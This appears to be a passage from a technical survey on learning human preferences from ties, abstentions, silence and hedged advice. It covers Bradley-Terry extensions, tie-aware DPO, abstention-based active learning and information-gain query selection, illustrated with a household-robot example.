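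$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-d}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+d}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

If $\delta$ is 0, this is the Bradley-Terry model again. It is also a softer version of the limit of discernibility that Benavoli and colleagues use, which is a sharp cutoff. With $\delta = 1$, the probabilities are:

| Gap in favour of A | "A" | "B" | "About equal" |
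|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Suppose the robot shows the owner two ways of arranging her jam jars. It starts by treating three possibilities as equally likely: she prefers the first by 3 points, she prefers the second by 3 points, or she likes them equally. If she says "about equal", the robot multiplies their probabilities by 0.10, 0.10 and 0.46 and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability that she likes them equally rises from 33 to 70 percent.

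The robot needs a value for $\delta$, which differs from person to person. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users whose $\delta$ ranged from 0 to 2. The robot learned faster when it knew each user's $\delta$, but even when it didn't, offering an "about equal" option worked better than forcing a choice.

### Discard it, split it or model it

When a person can't choose between two options, a system without a model of ties can discard the answer or count it as half a vote for each option. Christiano and colleagues recorded half a vote for each clip when contractors called two clips equally good, and left the pair out of the database when contractors couldn't compare them.

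In the jam jar example, if the system discards the answer, its belief that the arrangements are equally good stays at 33 percent. Counting the answer as half a vote for each arrangement raises that belief to 54 percent, and the threshold model raises it to 70 percent. The threshold model raises it more because it multiplies $P(A)$ by $P(B)$, which amounts to a whole vote for each arrangement.

The choice also affects the size of the gaps a system learns from many answers. Suppose people answer according to the threshold model with $\delta = 1$, and the system discards or splits the ties and then fits the Bradley-Terry formula.

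| True gap | Learned after discarding ties | Learned after splitting ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 2.61 |

If the true gap between A and B is 1, 100 people give about 50 votes for A, 12 for B and 38 ties. Discarding the ties leaves 50 against 12, which overstates A's advantage. Splitting them evenly gives 69 against 31, which understates it.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that splitting always shrinks the gap. With $\theta = e^{\delta}$, the learned gap is

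$$\hat{d} = d + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to $d$, so it shrinks the gap. Its size can't exceed $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.43 when $\delta$ is 1, but it can still remove a large share of a small gap. When $\delta$ is 2, very small gaps lose 58 percent of their size.

Liu and colleagues derived this for people who have no tie option and choose at random when they see no difference. These random choices split evenly on average, so forcing people to choose has the same effect as splitting ties, but it leaves no record of which answers were guesses.

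Whether discarding ties distorts the gap depends on how people produce them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two old models of ties. Rao and Kupper's model (1967) has the same form as the threshold model above. In Davidson's model (1970), the number of ties doesn't affect the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. If people behave as Davidson's model describes, a system that discards ties learns the right gap and only wastes some answers.

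Bıyık and colleagues let simulated users answer "about equal" in four tasks, then compared learning when those ties were used with learning when they were ignored. Using the ties improved learning in three tasks: driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching around obstacles with a robot arm. In the fourth, an abstract control problem, they made very little difference. This is evidence that the method works when people behave as the model assumes. The researchers also ran a study with real people, but those participants had to pick one of the two options.

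*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulates several teachers with different habits. The "equal" teacher gave half a vote each way when two clips had similar rewards. The "skip" teacher refused to compare two clips if both were bad. When a four-legged robot was learning to walk, both teachers produced better results than one that always named the better clip. Teachers that sometimes named the wrong clip often produced poor results.

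A perfect teacher names a winner even when the clips hardly differ, and the system gives that answer as much weight as a clear one. This probably explains the "equal" teacher's success. The "skip" teacher's success is more surprising, because the system threw away the information in the teacher's refusals. A system that modeled why this teacher skipped could have inferred that both clips were bad.

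These simulated teachers computed their answers from the true reward, so they could judge two clips equally good or equally poor, but they never overlooked anything important.

### When not knowing looks like not caring

Suppose the robot shows the owner two clips of itself clearing a shelf. It puts a bottle in a metal cabinet in one clip and beside the boiler in the other. The bottle contains paint thinner, but the label faces away from the camera. The robot read the label when it picked the bottle up, and it is 90 percent sure that the owner would prefer the cabinet by 3 points.

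Both shelves look equally tidy to her, so she says she can't tell which is better. If the robot records this as "about equal", its belief that she cares where it puts flammable liquids falls from 90 to 66 percent. Two more such answers about similar pairs reduce it to 30 and then 9 percent. The robot may then leave the next bottle beside the boiler to save a few seconds.

The mistake gets worse as the hazard gets more serious. In the threshold model, people hardly ever call two options equal when the gap is large. If the robot had been 90 percent sure that she would mind by 10 points, a single "about equal" would have cut that probability to 0.2 percent. She would never overlook such a large difference if she could see it, but she couldn't see it.

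Forcing her to choose doesn't help, because she would guess, and the guesses would cancel out over many pairs. The data would again suggest that the bottle's position doesn't matter.

The robot needs a response model that includes what she can see. Let $v$ be the probability that she notices the difference between the clips, and assume that she says "I can't tell" whenever she doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{"I can't tell"}) = (1 - v) + v\,P(\text{equal})$$

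When $v$ is 0.2, her answer has a probability of 82 percent if she would mind by 3 points and 89 percent if she wouldn't mind at all. The robot's belief that she would mind therefore falls only from 90 to 89 percent. With a gap of 10 points, the belief still falls only to 89 percent, so a rough estimate of $v$ prevents most of the damage.

Christiano and colleagues used a similar correction for errors. They assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference between the clips is. They used the same rate for every pair, but the owner's chance of missing a hazard depends on the pair. She will notice a ladder lying across the door in almost any clip, but hardly ever the contents of an unlabelled bottle.

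A person who is torn may also say "I can't tell", and recording that answer as a tie is just as misleading. When the owner can't decide whether to keep her father's suits, the robot should infer that one of her utility functions favours keeping them and another favours letting them go, possibly both by a large margin. If it records a tie instead, it will wrongly conclude that the suits hardly matter to her.

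Researchers can sometimes avoid such conflicts by ranking the criteria beforehand. In the human experiments for *S-EPOA* (2024), which concerns clips that are hard to tell apart, people compared 1.5-second clips of a simulated walker. Their instructions were to prefer the walker that stood upright, and to consider speed only if both or neither stood upright. The ranking made sense because the researchers had set the walker's goal and did the labelling themselves, but the owner has no such ranking for the suits.

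### Why leaving the pair out is not neutral

Discarding the owner's answer about the paint thinner would have left the robot's belief at 90 percent, which is much better than recording a tie. But discarding such answers also causes errors if people skip some kinds of pairs more often than others.

Suppose the robot asks about 100 pairs of arrangements. In each pair, one arrangement is tidy but leaves a container in the open, while the other is messier but locks the container away. Sixty of the containers hold wall paint, and the owner prefers the tidy arrangement for 54 of them. The other 40 hold dangerous chemicals, and she would want 36 of them locked away if she knew that. Most of these have no label, so she skips 30 of the questions about them. In nine of the ten she answers, she chooses to lock the container away.

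| | Prefers tidy | Prefers locked away | Fitted gap in favour of tidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she knew what was in every container | 58 | 42 | 0.32 |
| Answers left after discarding skips | 55 | 15 | 1.30 |

A reward function that treats all containers alike now overstates her preference for tidiness by a factor of four. The robot never recorded a false answer, but most of the pairs she skipped were ones where safety mattered.

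If the reward function distinguishes paint from chemicals, the problem is much smaller. The ten remaining answers about chemicals still show that she wants them locked away, although ten answers aren't many. A designer who discards skips should therefore record the skipped pairs and check whether they share a feature that the reward function leaves out.

### Using undecided pairs as data

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses undecided pairs to learn which clips are hard to compare. It represents each clip as a point, and moves two points closer together if the person finds the clips too similar to compare, or further apart if the person can choose. A second rule takes two comparisons at a time and places the winning clips near each other and the losing clips near each other. The system then mostly asks about clips that are far apart, since the person is more likely to be able to choose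 between them.

The simulated teacher skipped a pair of clips if their rewards differed by less than half the average reward of a clip. CLARIFY had the best average result in all nine tasks with this limit, and in eight of nine when the researchers raised it to 70 percent. With the lower limit, a robot arm trained with CLARIFY turned a dial successfully 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for the next best method.

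Only part of this improvement came from the rule that uses undecided pairs. Without that rule, the success rate was 71 percent for the dial, and 62 percent instead of 68 for an object-sweeping task. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

Mu and colleagues also tested CLARIFY with human labellers, who gave 100 answers in each of three runs with a simulated walker. They compared it with OPRL, which asks about the pairs its reward models disagree on most.

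| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs people could decide | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Reward earned by the trained walker | 421 | 266 |

In another experiment, people skipped more pairs and made more mistakes when the clips' true rewards were closer. This supports the assumption that when people can't decide between two clips, the clips are usually about equally good, at least for a walker whose faults are visible on screen.

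That assumption would be dangerous in the paint thinner case. CLARIFY would move the cabinet clip and the boiler clip closer together because the owner couldn't choose between them. It would then tend to avoid similar pairs, so she would have fewer chances to correct the mistake, even if a later clip showed the label.

### Ties in language model training

Developers train language models on comparisons too, with people or other models choosing the better of two answers. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO doesn't fit a separate reward function. It calculates an answer's reward from how much training has changed the answer's probability, so the gap between answers A and B is

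$$d = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets and that is unrelated to a person's reliability. Training puts $d$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable.

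Standard DPO needs a winner in every pair. Chen and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers for this reason. To find out what such pairs could contribute, they had a model translate each Chinese sentence into English 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The two translations whose scores differed most became a clear pair, and the two whose scores were closest became a tie.

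Adding the ties to standard DPO, with the translation that scored slightly higher labelled as the winner, made the model's translations worse. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with the threshold model or Davidson's model, and labelling the ties as ties, gave translations about as good as training on clear pairs alone. The model also stayed closer to its original behaviour. Summaries of online posts showed the same pattern.

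The researchers also checked whether the trained models could distinguish clear pairs from ties in almost 8,000 new pairs. With their best setting, the threshold model gave these results:

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% |
| Standard DPO, ties added as wins | 72% | 62% |
| Threshold model, ties added as ties | 75% | 72% |

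When two translations were equally good, a model trained only on clear pairs still tended to predict a probability close to 0 or 1 that one was better. Because ties had been discarded from its training data, it had learned that one answer is always much better.

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) use the same threshold model. For a clear pair, training aims for a reward gap above $\delta$ rather than above zero. For a tie, it lowers the probability of the answer with the higher reward and raises that of the other, unless the gap is already zero, in which case it leaves the model unchanged. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs, up to 30 percent of them ties. Both models predicted preferences better than when trained with DPO, and the method also did better than DPO on data without ties.

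The ties came from scores GPT-4 gave the answers. In one pair, both answers correctly say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both score 8.5. A widely used version of the dataset still records one as the winner. Calling this pair a tie makes sense, but in other tied pairs, each answer may be better in a different way. Each score combines several qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness, so a helpful answer with an error could tie with a correct but less useful one.

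Liu and colleagues likewise used language models to label ties, because they found few human datasets that included any. Chen and colleagues observed that instructions for human raters usually rule ties out. So these three studies give fairly good evidence that training can use pairs of answers that are about equally good, but they don't test what happens when a human rater can't tell which answer is better.

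The paint thinner problem could easily arise here. Suppose two answers about a medicine differ only in the maximum dose, and the rater doesn't know which dose is right. If the rater calls them equal, tie-aware training aims for a gap of zero, which keeps the original model's odds between the two answers. If that model gave the wrong dose one time in three, the tie pushes training to preserve that rate. The tie also counteracts comparisons in which a pharmacist picked the right dose.

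Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" give more detail than a win or a tie. A system can record "slightly better" as 70 percent of a vote for one answer and 30 percent for the other, which corresponds to a quality gap of 0.85 on a log-odds scale. However, a rater who is 70 percent sure which dose is safe might choose the same label, even though the gap is large and only its direction is uncertain. A system that treats this gap as small could let a friendlier tone outweigh the risk of an overdose.

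*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of an answer as uncertain instead of giving it a single score, and proves that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this approach. In principle, such a model can represent a rater who means "slightly better" with two narrow ranges of quality close together, and a rater who means "probably better" with two wide ranges that overlap. But a 70–30 label could come from either rater, so the system also needs to know which meaning was intended.

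## Learning from teachers who abstain, hedge or stay silent

Besides comparing two options, people can teach a system by labeling examples, praising or criticizing what it has just done, correcting it, or giving it advice beforehand. A teacher who is unsure may skip a label, praise something that is only roughly right, or say nothing.

### Finding a cut-off from skipped questions

The garage contains a crate of old paintbrushes, and the robot can measure each one's stiffness from 0 (soft) to 1 (solid). The owner wants to throw out every brush above a certain stiffness, but she can't say where the cut-off is. When the robot holds up a soft brush or a solid one, she can easily say whether to keep it. Near the cut-off she often declines to answer, which researchers call abstention.

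Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, show how a system can use the abstentions themselves to find the cut-off. They study active learning, in which the system chooses the examples it asks about. Their algorithm works like this:

1. It starts with an interval that contains the cut-off and asks about three points, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along.
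2. It keeps asking about these points and counts the answers and abstentions at each.
3. If the person answers more often at the quarter point than in the middle, the cut-off must be closer to the middle, so the algorithm drops the bottom quarter of the interval. The same comparison at the three-quarter point can remove the top quarter.
4. It also looks at the answers. If most answers at the quarter point are "keep", the cut-off lies above it, and the bottom quarter can go.
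5. When one of these differences is too large to be chance, it shortens the interval and starts again.

In one of their examples, the cut-off is at 0.3 and the person abstains with probability $1-\sqrt{|x-0.3|}$ at point $x$. The first three rounds could go as follows.

| Interval | Abstains at the quarter point | In the middle | At the three-quarter point | Can drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 78% | 55% | 33% | Top quarter |
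| 0 to 0.75 | 66% | 73% | 49% | Either end |
| 0 to 0.56 | 60% | 86% | 65% | Either end |

In the second round the difference is larger at the top, so the algorithm will usually drop that end. Finding the cut-off to within 0.01 takes 14 rounds.

The number of questions the algorithm needs depends on how the person behaves near the cut-off. Suppose that at distance $x$ from it she answers at least a share $x^\alpha$ of the questions, and that at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x^\beta)$ of her answers are wrong. The algorithm then needs about $\epsilon^{-\alpha-2\beta}$ questions to find the cut-off to within $\epsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. If her abstentions also rise steadily towards the cut-off, with no flat stretch, it needs only about $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, halving the error takes eight times as many questions in the first case and twice as many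 in the second. Yan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case, and this one doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

In the second case, the algorithm could find the cut-off from her abstentions alone. But if she abstains on 68 percent of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, her abstentions don't help locate the cut-off within that range, and the algorithm has to rely on her answers.

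If a person guesses at random whenever she would have abstained, she roughly squares the number of questions the algorithm has to ask, for example from 100 to 10,000. Yan and colleagues explain that a wrong label can mislead the algorithm, but an abstention never does.

That is true only under their assumptions that a person never abstains less often as cases get closer to the cut-off, and that how often she abstains depends only on the distance to it. She therefore has to be equally hesitant on both sides. A cautious owner who hesitates longer over things she might lose breaks the second assumption. So does an owner who abstains because she can't see what she is judging. If she skips questions about unlabelled bottles, the algorithm will look for her cut-off among the unlabelled bottles.

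The algorithm also treats every reply as independent, even when it asks about the same point again. One owner looking at one brush will usually give the same answer, so the robot would need many similar brushes or many people to get independent replies. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) deals with people whose abstention rate is unknown, including those who tend to abstain on one part of the subject, and adapts its questions to each person.

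### Asking someone who knows

If the owner doesn't recognise a tool, her brother might. Zhong, Tang and Zhou (2015), in *Active Learning from Crowds with Unsure Option*, use "unsure" replies to decide whom to ask. Their system trains one classifier for the task, such as telling rubbish from things worth keeping, and another for each person to predict which examples that person can label. It treats a firm label as a sign that the person knows about similar examples, and "unsure" as a sign that they don't.

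From the examples it expects somebody to know, the system picks the one with the least certain classification and sends it to the person it predicts is most likely to know the answer. Its predictions of what people know are poor at first, so if there is a more informative example that nobody seems to know, the system also asks the most promising person about that one.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with ten simulated people, each of whom knew one part of the data and labelled at least 90 percent of it correctly. On the rest, they said "unsure" or, if they had to answer, guessed and were right 50 to 60 percent of the time. Existing methods received far fewer wrong labels when people could say "unsure", even though the methods discarded those replies. The new method was even more accurate, and received far fewer "unsure" replies because it learned not to ask people about things they didn't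 know.

The simulated people knew exactly where their knowledge ended, which real people often don't. If the brother confidently mislabels every tool, the system will treat him as an expert on tools and send him more of them to label.

### What silence means

Praising or scolding a system takes less effort than answering its questions, but people respond to many of its actions with silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an early design that counted praise as a reward of 0.5, scolding as −0.5 and silence as 0.

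In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue that silence means different things from different people. Many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore the rest, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. But if a trainer only scolds, silence means approval.

In their model, the trainer judges whether each action was right, and misjudges it with probability $\varepsilon$. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise scolds. The chance of silence is therefore

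$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-, \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

Their first algorithm, SABL, starts with every action equally likely to be right and updates by Bayes' rule. For example, the robot could put a roll of tape in any of four places. It chooses the drawer, and the owner says nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, its belief that the drawer is right changes from 25 percent to:

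| Owner's habit | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67% |

A robot rarely knows a person's habit in advance, so a second algorithm, I-SABL, infers it. Once praise and scolding have made the right action clear in some situations, the algorithm can see how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions there. In every situation it then picks the action with the highest value of

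$$\alpha\,(\text{praises} - \text{scoldings}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

The weight $\beta$ is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval. The estimates of how she uses silence and of which actions are right depend on each other, so the algorithm recalculates them in turn until its choices stop changing.

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats. Volunteers, many of them from dog-training groups, mostly praised the dog in 125 of 227 sessions, responded to both right and wrong actions in 93, mostly scolded in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk who trained the same dog responded to both right and wrong actions in 85 percent of sessions.

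In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. This version of SABL ignored silence, so its advantage came from treating praise and scolding as evidence about the right action. The second study tested the value of interpreting silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for the version that ignored silence. The difference is large, but only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and nearly all had experience training real dogs. The benefit of interpreting silence is probably smaller with people who respond to everything.

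A learner that is wrong about how its trainer gives feedback can do worse than one that ignores silence. In a simulation with a trainer who mostly praised, I-SABL identified the task after 69 steps on average, while a version that ignored silence took 153. A version that assumed the trainer mostly scolded failed in most runs, because it treated the trainer's silence after mistakes as approval.

None of these algorithms allows for a trainer who doesn't know the answer. If the owner has no idea where the tape belongs and says nothing, a robot that is used to her praise will become 95 percent sure that the drawer is wrong. A small change to the model would help, such as assuming that half the time she doesn't know and stays silent. The chance of silence is then 57 percent if the drawer is right and 93 percent if it is wrong, so the robot's belief that the drawer is right falls only from 25 to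 17 percent.

The meaning of a trainer's silence can also change over time. One participant let mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, and punished them later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people's praise and criticism depend on how the learner is currently behaving. After the robot has tidied a hundred shelves, the owner may say nothing because she is used to it.

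### Praise from someone who doesn't know the best answer

Loftin and colleagues assume that the trainer has one right action in mind and considers all the others equally wrong. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, consider trainers who aren't sure which action is best and also praise actions that come close. The actions lie on a scale, such as the brightness of a lamp. If $D$ is the distance from the level the trainer likes best, then

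$$P(\text{praise}) = \mu^+ e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad P(\text{scolding}) = \mu^-\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{-D^2/2\sigma^2}\right]$$

and otherwise she says nothing. Here $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the highest chances of praise and scolding, and a larger $\sigma$ means that she praises a wider range of levels. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.01, leaves a slight chance that she scolds even the best level. With $\sigma = 1$, $\mu^+ = 0.9$ and $\mu^- = 0.6$, the probabilities are:

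| Distance from the best level | Praise | Scolding | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 3 | 1% | 59% | 40% |

A single word of praise therefore suggests that the lamp is close to the right level, but not that it is exactly right.

The algorithm finds the best level and $\sigma$ by alternating between them. It first holds $\sigma$ fixed, averages over the possible values of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, and picks the level that best explains the feedback so far. Then it holds that level fixed and adjusts $\sigma$. If she praises the best level 90 percent of the time and the next one 50 percent, the ratio is 0.56, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.92. The ratio doesn't depend on $\mu^+$, so the algorithm can estimate $\sigma$ without knowing how generous she is with praise.

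Forty students used the method to teach a lamp how bright it should be for reading, watching videos and talking. They also tried three other methods.

| Method | Steps per activity | Total squared distance from the final level |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' algorithm | 6.0 | 13 |
| Student sets the brightness directly | 7.9 | 18 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 | 23 |
| Feedback as numerical reward | 14.7 | 40 |

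Surprisingly, students took longer when they could simply choose a level. He and colleagues explain that people had to compare similar levels to find their favourite, and often jumped from a level that was too bright to one that was much too dark. However, each test ended when the student was satisfied, and the researchers counted the final level as the student's preference. A method could therefore do well by quickly reaching a level that was good enough.

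Another experiment avoids this problem. Forty people trained a virtual dog to catch rats that appeared at random around a point the researchers had chosen, so even the best position sometimes failed. The algorithm again needed the fewest steps and ended up closest to the best positions. It also beat I-SABL and the numerical method when simulated trainers didn't follow its feedback model.

The model still describes hesitation poorly. Depending on $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, silence becomes either steadily more likely or steadily less likely with distance, so the model can't represent someone who praises good levels, criticizes bad ones and stays silent about those in between.

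### Advice that comes with doubt

Advice comes before the action, so it can prevent a mistake. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) lets advisers express how uncertain they are about their advice to an agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. An adviser's opinion of an action consists of belief $b$ that it is good, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to one. This notation, called subjective logic, separates an adviser who has strong evidence on both sides ($b = d = 0.5$) from one who has no idea ($u = 1$), whereas a single probability of 50 percent could mean either.

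Their agent crosses a frozen lake, one square at a time, to reach a goal without falling into a hole. At first it is equally likely to move in each of four directions. The method treats the 25 percent chance of each move as an opinion with $b_1 = 0.25$, $d_1 = 0.75$ and $u_1 = 0$. An adviser some distance away then warns of a hole to the right, with $b_2 = 0$, $d_2 = 0.5$ and $u_2 = 0.5$. The fused belief in moving right is

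$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1 + b_1b_2}{1 - b_1d_2 - b_2d_1} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.143$$

After the method rescales the probabilities of the four moves to add up to one, the agent moves right 16 percent of the time and in each other direction 28 percent of the time. With $u_2 = 0.8$, the same warning would have lowered the probability of moving right from 25 percent to only 21 percent before rescaling, and with $u_2 = 1$ it would have changed nothing.

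Because the policy has no uncertainty of its own, this calculation gives the same result as Bayes' rule. It treats a warning with $u_2 = 0.5$ as half as likely when the move is good as when it is bad. The adviser's uncertainty therefore serves as a response model, and it has to be roughly accurate for the same reason a response model does.

Dagenais and David tested the method on a lake of 144 squares, a fifth of which were holes. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 10,000 attempts, averaged over 30 runs. An agent without advice reached the goal 607 times.

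| Uncertainty | Computer advises on all squares | Person advises on 10% | Person advises on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | 629 |

Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain opinions help. But they tested the same advice at different levels of uncertainty, and that advice correctly identified the holes and the goal. The table therefore shows how much an agent loses by discounting good advice, not how it would perform with an adviser who is unsure and often wrong. The human advisers also seem to have been the researchers.

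In a more realistic test, two people each advised on 10 percent of the squares, and the method treated their advice as less certain the farther a square was from the adviser. The agent reached the goal 7,552 times when the advisers stood at the start and the goal, but 4,925 times when they stood in the other two corners. Good advice near the start kept the agent from falling into holes early, so it had more chances to learn.

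Nobody in these experiments stated how unsure they were. Dagenais and David calculated uncertainty from distance because they expected people to find it hard to quantify. A robot would still have to convert the owner's "I think so" into a value of $u$ to use it, which is as difficult as turning "probably" into a percentage. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses the same notation for people who guide an agent in transforming engineering models.

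A confident system may hardly react to corrections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (2019) weighs a correction against the policy according to how uncertain each is, but ensures that a correction always has a significant effect. This lets an owner who is right correct an overconfident robot, but it also gives a half-hearted correction more influence than it may deserve.

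### Lower the weight or ask again

These designs differ in where they get the person's uncertainty from, what they do with it, and what happens when the person is sure but wrong.

| Design | Source of the uncertainty | Effect | Teacher who is sure but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Stated by abstaining | Changes what to ask next | Can move the cut-off if wrong more than half the time |
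| Zhong and colleagues | Stated as "unsure" | Changes what and whom to ask | Looks like an expert |
| Loftin and colleagues | Fixed error rate | Limits the weight of each response | Soon convinces the system |
| He and colleagues | Inferred from the spread of praise | Limits the weight of each response | Shifts the preferred action |
| Dagenais and David | Set by the researchers or by distance | Lowers the weight of advice | Can rule out a good action |

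Only the two labelling methods use a person's uncertainty to choose another question. The others give the response less weight and carry on, which makes sense when an agent can try things thousands of times at no risk. In the garage, a robot that gave the owner's hedged reply the right weight but did nothing more would keep the box and miss the chance to look inside. Dagenais and David suggest that future agents could ask for advice when it matters most.

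Lowering the weight also depends on the teacher showing some doubt. With the numbers used for the roll of tape, an owner who mostly praises can make the robot 99 percent sure of the wrong drawer by praising it twice. In the frozen lake, a warning with no uncertainty reduces the probability of a move to zero, whatever it was before. If the adviser is wrong, an agent that strictly follows the fused policy never finds out, because it never makes that move.

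Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, look for other signs that advice is bad. Their agent keeps a separate level of trust for each situation, because a person can be wrong about one part of a task and right about the rest. Trust is the lowest of three scores:

- **Consistency.** If eight of the last ten pieces of advice in a situation agree, the score is 0.6. If only half agree, it is 0.
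- **Hindsight.** The score is high if following the advice has led to some of the best total rewards so far.
- **Behaviour.** Slow answers and a lot of facial movement lower the score.

In a simulation, a teacher gave bad advice on one square of a grid. When the bad advice varied, an agent that scored advice on consistency and hindsight learned faster than one that slowly lowered its trust in all advice. When the bad advice was always the same, those two scores brought no clear benefit. Adding the behaviour score helped, but the simulated teacher showed doubt in 95 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong. A teacher who was sure of the same mistake every time would show no doubt, and the agent would have to discover a better action by itself before hindsight could lower its trust.

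*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) proposes that a system with several teachers estimate how reliable each one is as their feedback comes in. A robot with a single owner can't do this, and learning later that a teacher was unreliable is little help if the robot has already sent a box to landfill.

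## Choosing questions the person can answer

A system can prevent some uncertain answers by asking better questions. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast its owner would like it to carry her jam jars, and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be her favourite. If it only tries to reduce its own uncertainty, it will look for a question that rules out half of those speeds, and ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a pair Bıyık and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. A correct answer would be very useful, but she can't tell the two speeds apart, so she can only guess.

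### Why identical options can get the top score

Volume removal, a popular way to choose questions, leads to this mistake. The robot gives a weight to every reward function the person might have. Each answer reduces the weight of the reward functions that made it unlikely, and the robot asks the question that it expects to remove the most weight. The score of a question is

$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

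where $P(q)$ is the robot's probability of hearing answer $q$. With two options, the score can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 whenever the robot expects each answer half the time.

Two identical clips therefore get the top score. Whatever the owner wants, she picks each clip with a probability of 50 percent, so her answer halves the weight of every reward function. Under volume removal, this counts as removing half of the total weight. But when the robot rescales the weights to add up to one, its belief is the same as before.

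Bıyık and colleagues prove that when questions are scored by volume removal, none scores higher than one with identical options. They add that volume removal works in practice only because the top-scoring question is hard to find, so search algorithms usually return a different one, which may be more informative.

### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which they write as a difference:

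$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits and $\omega$ is what the person wants. $H(\text{answer})$ is the robot's uncertainty about what she will say. The subtracted term is her own uncertainty when she answers, averaged over everything she might want. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

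For example, suppose the owner is equally likely to prefer slow or fast carrying. If the robot offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, she picks the speed that matches her preference 52 percent of the time. If it offers 3 and 7, she does so 95 percent of the time.

| | Identical clips | 4.9 or 5.1 | 3 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
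| Owner's uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.29 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

Volume removal scores these three questions equally, while information gain scores the third clearly higher. Information gain also needs no separate term for how easy a question is to answer, and it takes about as much computing as volume removal.

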